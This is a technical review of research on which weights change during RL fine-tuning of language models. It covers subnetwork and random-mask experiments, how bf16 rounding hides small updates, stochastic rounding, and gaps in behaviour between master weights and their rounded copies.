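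Rounding gives a more basic reason to expect the two models to match. Outputs and gradients depend only on the bf16 copy, so freezing a weight whose bf16 value never changes during the full run doesn't change the outputs or the other weights' gradients at any step. Adam also updates each weight separately, so the masked run would repeat the full run almost exactly, even if the master weights outside the mask had been moving throughout the full run.

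Small differences between the masked run and the original could still come from random sampling, gradient clipping, or weights that changed temporarily and then returned to their starting values. Freezing these temporarily changed weights might also explain the lower DPO loss. But the two runs should be very similar under both the subnetwork view and the rounding view, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them.

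Mukherjee and colleagues report no run with a random mask of the same size, which would have tested whether the choice of weights matters. They suggest reusing part of a subnetwork in later runs, but they did not retrain a model with a mask from a different seed or dataset. Such a mask would not have relied on knowing which weights changed in the run being repeated.

### Masks chosen before training

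Zhu and colleagues avoided hindsight by computing masks from the starting model alone. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO under five masks. One mask selected weights at random, taking the same share of each layer's weights as their recommended mask. The others used the principal weights (those that dominate a low-rank reconstruction of each matrix), the smallest weights, or combinations of the two.

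| Weights trained | Share of linear-layer weights | Average score, 320 steps | Average score, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Non-principal or small (recommended) | 74.0% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |

The researchers also tracked how far each model's outputs moved from those of the starting model. The run with the recommended mask followed full training most closely, while the principal-only run moved slowly and had the lowest scores. The researchers take this as confirmation that their theory identifies the weights RL needs.

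The random mask makes that conclusion less certain. It trailed the recommended mask by only 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 points after 500. Almost all of the gap at 500 steps comes from one test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the recommended mask scored 40.3 percent and the random mask scored 34.7 percent. The two models tied on MATH-500, and the random mask was slightly ahead on a third test. The AIME has only 30 problems. Averaging 64 answers to each problem reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

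The gap between principal and non-principal weights is better evidence that the choice of weights matters, because both masks trained half the weights and the non-principal mask scored about 1.5 points higher at both lengths. But weight size could explain the gap, because principal weights tend to be large. At the paper's usual learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 320 training steps of four updates each would move a weight by about $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ if the updates went in random directions. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to round to a new bf16 value. The principal-only mask may therefore have selected weights that rounding mostly kept from changing.

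Training with the mask of small weights updated fewer weights than training with the random mask but scored higher at both lengths, which supports this reading. Repeating the comparison with principal and non-principal weights of equal size would show whether principal weights are a poor choice for any reason other than their size.

The recommended mask is also a mild test of freezing because it froze only about a quarter of the linear-layer weights, whereas the five published RL models trained from the same starting point left 36 to 54 percent of their weights unchanged.

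### Random masks with 1 percent of the weights

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, froze far more. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Before each run, they randomly chose a share of the weights in every matrix to train and froze the rest.

Nearly all of 20 random masks, each leaving 1 percent of the weights trainable, matched or exceeded full training on mathematics and on a name-sorting task. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as expected by chance. Performance stayed close to full training down to about 0.05 percent of the weights and dropped sharply at 0.01 percent. Training the weights in a random mask also worked better than training only the first or last layer.

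These results are strong evidence against the idea that RL depends on one particular subnetwork. If almost any random 1 percent of the weights is enough, the success of Mukherjee and colleagues' mask is not evidence that it picked out special weights.

However, the random masks needed much higher learning rates. A simple calculation suggests why. If each trained weight takes a step of size $\eta$ against its gradient $g_i$, the loss changes by about

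$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|,$$

where $S$ is the set of trained weights. A random 1 percent of the weights contributes about 1 percent of this sum, so the learning rate must be about 100 times higher to reduce the loss equally fast. The rates used for the 1.5B model fit this well until the masks become very small.

| Share of weights trained | Learning rate used | Rate that would offset the smaller share |
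|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0.1% | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 0.01% | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| 0.001% | $1 \times 10^{-2}$ | $1 \times 10^{-1}$ |

At 0.01 percent, the offsetting learning rate would move a typical weight by its full size in one step. The calculation assumes small steps, so it stops being valid at about the same point that performance breaks down.

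It also helps explain why training with a random mask did worse than full training in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If they kept the learning rate the same, freezing a random quarter of the weights would have slowed learning by about a quarter. The trained weights can make up for the frozen ones only by moving further.

Adewuyi and colleagues argue instead that only a few directions in weight space noticeably change a model's outputs, and that each direction is spread over so many weights that a random sample can reproduce it. They estimate about 44 such directions from 150 gradients of a 0.5B model, but 150 gradients cannot reveal more than 150 directions. Performance also dropped sharply when training was limited to about 49,000 weights, roughly a thousand times the estimated number of directions, so the estimate does not explain where training fails.

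The experiments covered small models and runs of only 100 to 150 steps. Masked training collapsed more often than full training. The researchers caution that harder tasks may need more trainable weights. They also conjecture that random masks could cause more forgetting because those masks include principal weights, but they did not test this.

Other methods also improve models without the usual pattern of changes. Mukherjee and colleagues' SGD runs matched AdamW's scores while visibly changing fewer than 0.02 percent of the weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* describes a method that learns which weights to set to zero in one type of matrix and leaves all others unchanged. On the largest models tested, the method matched the accuracy of full training. Which weights change therefore depends heavily on the training method, even when the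 scores are similar.

### Dispensable and ineffective updates

Freezing experiments test only whether updates are dispensable, meaning that training can succeed without them. They don't test whether updates are ineffective, meaning that undoing them after training leaves the model's behaviour the same.

A toy model with two weights shows the difference. Its output is $w_1 + w_2$, the weights start at 1 and 2, and training should raise the output from 3 to 4. Each step moves all trainable weights by the same amount.

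| What happens | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Train both weights | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Freeze $w_2$ and train $w_1$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Train both, then undo the change to $w_2$ | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Freeze $w_2$, train $w_1$, then delete $w_2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Training succeeds with $w_2$ frozen, so $w_2$ did not need to change. But when both weights are trained, undoing the change to $w_2$ afterwards loses half of the improvement. Even when $w_2$ is frozen, the model still uses its original value, so deleting it ruins the output.

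The example also shows why many different masks can work. Training can succeed with either $w_1$ or $w_2$ frozen, but not with both frozen. Similarly, the 20 masks of Adewuyi and colleagues, which barely overlap, suggest that almost no particular weight has to move, although some weights must.

Real models can show the same contrast. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, undoing a random half of an RL model's weight changes lowered its average score by 5.6 points. Those changes contributed to the model's performance, even though the random-mask results suggest that a new run could have succeeded without changing those weights.

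The weights outside Mukherjee and colleagues' subnetwork are harder to test this way because their bf16 values are the same before and after training, so there is no visible change to undo. Any change is in the fp32 master weights, and testing its effect would require saving those weights and running the model with and without it.

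## Whether updates lost in rounding affect behaviour

Most weights keep their bf16 values through an RL run, but the small updates that rounding hides can still change how a model behaves. In experiments by Gao and Gao, models usually learned faster when those updates reached the bf16 copy without delay. In ordinary runs, the fp32 master weights also sometimes scored far worse than the bf16 copies made from them. When training keeps no master weights, updates lost in rounding are never recovered, and Singh found that this can make a robot-control model lose most of its success.

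### Two meanings of "functionally unchanged"

Let $w_0$ be a weight's value before training, $\theta$ its fp32 master value afterwards, and $q$ the bf16 value made from $\theta$. The total movement has a visible part and a hidden part:

$$\theta - w_0 = (q - w_0) + (\theta - q).$$

For an unchanged weight, $q = w_0$ and the visible part is zero. In this sense the weight is functionally unchanged by definition.

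The other sense concerns the part of the update hidden by rounding, which is at most half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values for each weight. That is too small for one weight to matter, but small changes can add up across billions of weights. If $n$ weights each shift an output by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the total shift is $n\varepsilon$. If the directions are random, the total is only about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. For a million weights, the shift is about a thousand times larger when the directions agree than when they are random.

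Training pushes weights in directions that work together. Shiromani measured how much this matters by randomizing the sign of every weight change in published models while keeping its size. For updates from RL with verifiable rewards, this reduced the effect on the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, by a factor of 264 to 1,226. A test of the updates lost in rounding therefore has to include all of them together.

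### The effect of one optimizer step

Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With ordinary rounding, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the bf16 values changed per step. One experiment used 64 knights-and-knaves puzzles, which ask who is lying and who is telling the truth. When the model generated answers from fp32 weights, one optimizer step raised its accuracy from 17 to 84 percent. Its accuracy was still only 19 percent after three steps when it used the rounded bf16 copy.

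The updates that rounding held back clearly had a large joint effect, since a gap of 65 points is far too large to be chance, even with 64 puzzles. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate in the direction that reduces the loss, so small movements add up especially well. A jump this large probably reflects something easy to change, such as the format or length of the answers, rather than a new ability to reason.

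### How stochastic rounding works

Gao and Gao pass small updates on by replacing ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding. If a master weight $\theta$ lies between the neighbouring bf16 values $a$ and $b$, the software chooses $b$ with probability

$$\frac{\theta - a}{b - a}$$

and $a$ otherwise. The average result is exactly $\theta$.

Take a weight that starts at the bf16 value 0.0100098 and rises by $10^{-6}$ at each step. The next bf16 value is 0.0100708.

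| Steps | Master weight | Ordinary rounding gives | Chance that stochastic rounding gives 0.0100708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100098 | 0.0100098 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0100108 | 0.0100098 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.0100198 | 0.0100098 | 16.4% |
| 30 | 0.0100398 | 0.0100098 | 49.2% |
| 31 | 0.0100408 | 0.0100708 | 50.8% |
| 61 | 0.0100708 | 0.0100708 | 99.9% |

Stochastic rounding makes some individual weights less accurate, since it can miss the master value by almost a full spacing, while ordinary rounding misses by at most half. Its benefit is that the errors tend to cancel across many weights. After one step, about 16,400 out of a million such weights jump by a full spacing, and their total movement equals that of a million master weights moving by $10^{-6}$ each. Ordinary rounding moves none of them, so all the errors are in the opposite direction to the update and cannot cancel.

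### Why the loss must use the same copy

Stochastic rounding can ruin training if it applies only to the copy of the model that generates answers, while the trainer still uses ordinary rounding. The trainer and generator then assign different probabilities to the same token for reasons unrelated to learning, which distorts the ratio that GRPO clips.

Hugging Face traced a related failure in its small experiment on short answers, when the trainer computed in fp32 and the generator in bf16. Suppose numerical error alone makes the trainer's log-probability for a token 0.25 higher than the generator's. The ratio of the two probabilities is then $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$, above the usual clipping limit of 1.2. If the token belongs to a good answer, clipping removes its gradient as if training had already raised its probability.

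The team calls this phantom clipping. At the third step, clipping affected 13.5 percent of tokens in the mismatched run, compared with 1.0 percent when the trainer also computed in bf16. The mismatched run failed to converge, but it succeeded when the team raised the limit so high that clipping almost never occurred. Some of the mismatch came from bf16 arithmetic rather than from the rounded weights, so the experiment does not measure the effect of weight rounding alone.

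Gao and Gao avoid the mismatch by computing the loss on the same copy of the model that generated the answers, then applying the gradient to the master weights. They call this combination Fair Cast. In a version that used stochastic rounding but did not compute the loss on that copy, the score of a model with 0.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 61 to 13 percent within 19 steps.

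They also tried error feedback, which stores each rounding error and adds it back before the next rounding. Without the matching loss, all four long runs with error feedback fell to zero accuracy. Nazemi and colleagues likewise found that stochastic rounding in the generator alone left rewards well below those of FP16 training.

### Faster learning, often with a similar end point

Gao and Gao compared Fair Cast with ordinary rounding in 25 pairs of runs with matching settings and seeds, most of them 150 steps long. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point of ordinary rounding in six, and behind in one. The table shows some of the final scores.

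| Task | Weights in the model | Runs with each method | Ordinary rounding | Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 1.7 billion | 3 and 4 | 33% | 57% |
| Knights-and-knaves | 0.6 billion | 1 | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Knights-and-knaves | 4 billion | 1 | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.6 billion | 3 | 71.3% | 76.4% |
| MATH, levels 3–5 | 0.6 billion | 3 | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| MATH, levels 3–5 | 1.7 billion | 1 | 66.4% | 65.6% |
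| MBPP+ (programming) | 1.7 billion | 4 | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| Nim (a game) | 1.7 billion | 1 | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| List functions | 1.7 billion | 1 | 66.8% | 52.3% |

The average lead was 6.1 points, but three pairs on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, account for well over half of the total. The other 22 pairs have an average lead of about 2.5 points. The 6.1 figure also appears to include only the better of two Fair Cast zebra runs with the same seed. The other run fell to 34 percent in its last fifteen steps.

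On the zebra puzzles, the runs with ordinary rounding reached about 57 percent accuracy before their answers grew towards the length limit and accuracy collapsed. A run that generated answers in fp32 reached 69 percent, which suggests that rounding helped cause the collapse.

Many of the smaller leads could be noise. The standard error of a single comparison is about 3 points with 512 test problems and 6 points with 128. Several comparisons used only one run per method, all use the same training code, and the largest model in the 25 pairs has 4 billion weights. On two other models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the differences between methods were within noise. Still, 18 wins and one loss would be surprising if the rounding rule made no difference.

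Nazemi and colleagues provide independent support from models with 1.5 to 30 billion weights. At the same learning rate, models trained in FP16 learned faster than those trained in bf16, even when the trainer and generator were made to compute identical probabilities for the same weights. Nazemi and colleagues also simulated formats with the range of bf16 but more mantissa bits, and each added bit sped up learning. With stochastic rounding, models trained in bf16 learned as fast as those trained in FP16.

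On problems from a mathematics competition, ordinary bf16 training usually caught up later. Doubling its learning rate also closed the speed gap, but at the same reward, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was then about 1.5 times as large.

The bf16 copy can catch up under ordinary rounding because rounding suppresses the most movement at the start, when every master weight is in the middle of its rounding cell. Once the master weights have spread evenly across their cells, a step of $10^{-6}$ moves about 1.6 percent of the weights near 0.01 across a boundary. Each of these changes by $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ in the bf16 copy, so the copy also moves by $10^{-6}$ on average. The copy can therefore move as fast as the master weights on average even if few of its values change per step, though it may still be behind by the amount suppressed earlier.

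Miahi and Belilovsky sometimes saw a similar early delay when several trainers exchanged only the updates large enough to change a bf16 value and saved the rest for later. By the end of training, the results were within the variation between seeds.

### A task on which delay helps

On list functions, a task about transforming lists, Gao and Gao found that faster updates led to a worse model. By step 29, the Fair Cast model had stopped showing its reasoning and gave only a final answer, typically 13 characters long. It finished at 52.3 percent, while the model trained with ordinary rounding kept writing derivations of about 600 tokens and reached 66.8 percent.

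To test whether the delay itself helped, they added one deliberately. Instead of rounding the current master weights $\theta_t$, they rounded a running average of them,

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta_t,$$

which trails the master weights by about $1/\alpha$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.05$, or a delay of about 20 steps, two runs reached 70.7 and 70.9 percent, and the model kept its full derivations. With a delay of about 100 steps, the score was 66.6 percent, close to that of ordinary rounding.

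Withholding the updates therefore did more than slow progress, because the delay gave the model more time to explore longer answers before it settled on short ones. Gao and Gao cannot yet predict which tasks benefit from a delay.

### When the master weights behave differently from their copy

RL software usually checks for numerical problems by comparing the probabilities that the trainer and the generator compute for the same token. In ordinary mixed-precision training, both use the same bf16 copy of the weights, so the comparison cannot show how far the master weights have moved. Gao and Gao also compared the copy with the master weights.

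The average absolute difference in log-probability per token between the trainer and the generator stayed near 0.01. The same measure between the master weights and their bf16 copy grew from about zero to 0.10–0.16 on mathematics problems and to about 0.45 on knights-and-knaves puzzles. A difference of 0.45 means that one version gives the token about 1.6 times the probability that the other does.

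These differences sometimes had a large effect on scores. In five of nine runs with ordinary rounding, the master weights scored at least 12 points below their bf16 copy at some checkpoint, and in two runs a gap that large remained at the end. The largest gap was on the programming test HumanEval+, where the copy scored 59.8 percent and the master weights 9.1 percent. With Fair Cast, the two stayed within three points at every checkpoint in 12 runs, so fp32 arithmetic alone does not explain the gap.

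Releasing a model in a different number format can change its behaviour. Gao and Gao converted saved master weights to several formats and tested each version.

| Training run | bf16 | FP8 made from bf16 | FP16 | FP8 made from FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, ordinary rounding | 58.5% | 60.4% | 16.5% | 28.1% |
| Countdown (arithmetic), ordinary rounding | 21.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
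| HumanEval+, Fair Cast | 64.6% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 61.0% |

FP16 is precise enough to preserve much of the small weight changes that rounding to bf16 removes, so it also preserves the change in behaviour. Converting the bf16 weights to FP8 afterwards cannot restore what was lost. In the first run, the FP16 version's answers averaged 1,679 tokens, compared with 344 for the bf16 version.

One possible reason the more precise weights perform worse is that the training gradients come from the bf16 copy. If an update does not change that copy, the next batch can produce the same correction again. Suppose the best change for a group of weights near 0.01 is $10^{-5}$ each. At $10^{-6}$ per step, their master weights reach that change after ten steps, but the bf16 values stay the same until step 31. By then the master weights have moved about three times as far as they should. Real weights vary in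 size, and their bf16 values do not all change at the same step, but this kind of overshooting could explain the low scores.

Updates lost in rounding do not always have a large effect on a model's outputs. Shiromani reran the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B with fp32 master weights and rounded the result to bf16. About 48 percent of the weights returned to their starting values, yet the update's effect on outputs, relative to a random change of equal size, changed by only 3 percent. This measures the size of the effect, not accuracy. DPO also learns from fixed answers. The run lasted almost 3,000 steps, so the more important changes had more time to grow large enough to survive rounding to bf16.

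### Why the float32 experiment found no difference

Shenfeld and colleagues reported identical performance in bf16 and float32, which seems to contradict these results. The most likely explanation is that their RL runs on language models used learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 10 to 50 times the rate that Gao and Gao used. A weight near 0.01 takes 31 steps of $10^{-6}$ to leave the middle of its rounding cell, but only four steps of $10^{-5}$ or one of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. At the higher rates, the delay would almost disappear if the runs kept master weights, and far more updates would survive rounding if they did not.

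Hugging Face's small experiment fits this explanation. Two combinations of formats failed at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but converged at $10^{-5}$.

The comparisons also differ in what they measure. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models after training, when a run that learned more slowly could already have caught up. Their language-model tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, whereas Gao and Gao found the largest effects on logic puzzles with long answers.

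It is also unclear which parts of the computation changed format in the float32 experiment, while Fair Cast changes only the weight conversion and the copy used for the loss. Both results could be correct. The float32 experiment is weak evidence that hidden updates are harmless at the lower learning rates common in RL.

### When rounding loses updates for good

Singh tested the effect of pure bf16 training on two robot-control models, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, using supervised training on 454 demonstrations of a simulated object-handling task. Singh compared the usual recipes, which store most of the trainable weights only in bf16, with training that kept all the trainable weights in fp32. Each figure below averages two or three runs of 500 attempts.

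| Model | Learning rate | Success with the usual recipe | Success with fp32 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | $10^{-5}$ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| SmolVLA | $10^{-4}$ | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, new plan every 10 actions | $10^{-4}$ | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 89.0% | 97.7% |

The gap in success rates is largest at the lower learning rates, where rounding erases more of the updates. In SmolVLA runs with all trainable weights in bf16, rounding erased at least 96 percent of updates at every check at the lower rate and at least 79 percent at the higher one. The training loss was a poor indicator of the gap. For $\pi_{0.5}$ at the lower rate, the final loss was 0.25 with the usual recipe and 0.19 with fp32 weights, but the success rates differed by almost 76 points.

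The models trained at lower learning rates were undertrained even with fp32 weights, so the results exaggerate how much rounding hurts in practice. Losing updates also resembles lowering the learning rate, so a higher rate might recover much of the lost performance, but Singh did not test this. Adam's running averages were also in bf16, which could also have contributed, but the pattern across learning rates suggests that the lost weight updates were the main cause.

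A lower effective learning rate may not be the whole explanation. In the SFT and DPO runs described earlier, Shiromani found that pure bf16 training moved the weights a shorter distance and made each unit of movement up to seven times less effective at changing the outputs, measured by KL divergence. Training for longer would therefore not necessarily produce the same update.

The effect of losing updates to rounding depends on the model. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) fine-tuned language models that convert each stored weight to one of three values before using it. For Falcon-E, either stochastic rounding or a method that compensates for rounding errors raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points over ordinary bf16 training. For BitNet 2B-4T, neither method clearly improved accuracy, although both lowered the model's prediction error.

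These studies show that updates too small to change a bf16 value can be necessary for learning. They concern supervised training and DPO, so they do not establish how much permanently losing these updates would harm RL on language models.

### Which sense of "unchanged" survives

The comparisons between master weights and bf16 copies do not isolate the effect of the weights that count as unchanged, because weights that have moved to a new bf16 value usually also differ slightly from their masters. The bell-curve model from earlier sections suggests that after 150 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, roughly nine in ten weights would still have their starting bf16 values, so these weights probably account for most of the movement lost in rounding. A direct test would restore the master values of only those weights, leave the rest in bf16, and score the model. No published study appears to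 have done this.

Weights that keep their old values in a bf16 model are "functionally unchanged" in the literal sense, because the weights that visibly changed account for the whole difference in behaviour from the starting model. But this does not always mean that training's updates to the unchanged weights had no functional effect. Those updates can alter behaviour when the weights are stored in a finer format, and delaying or discarding them can alter what the model learns.

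With stochastic rounding, chance also partly determines which weights count as unchanged. Two copies rounded from the same master weights would have different update masks, even if they behaved almost identically.
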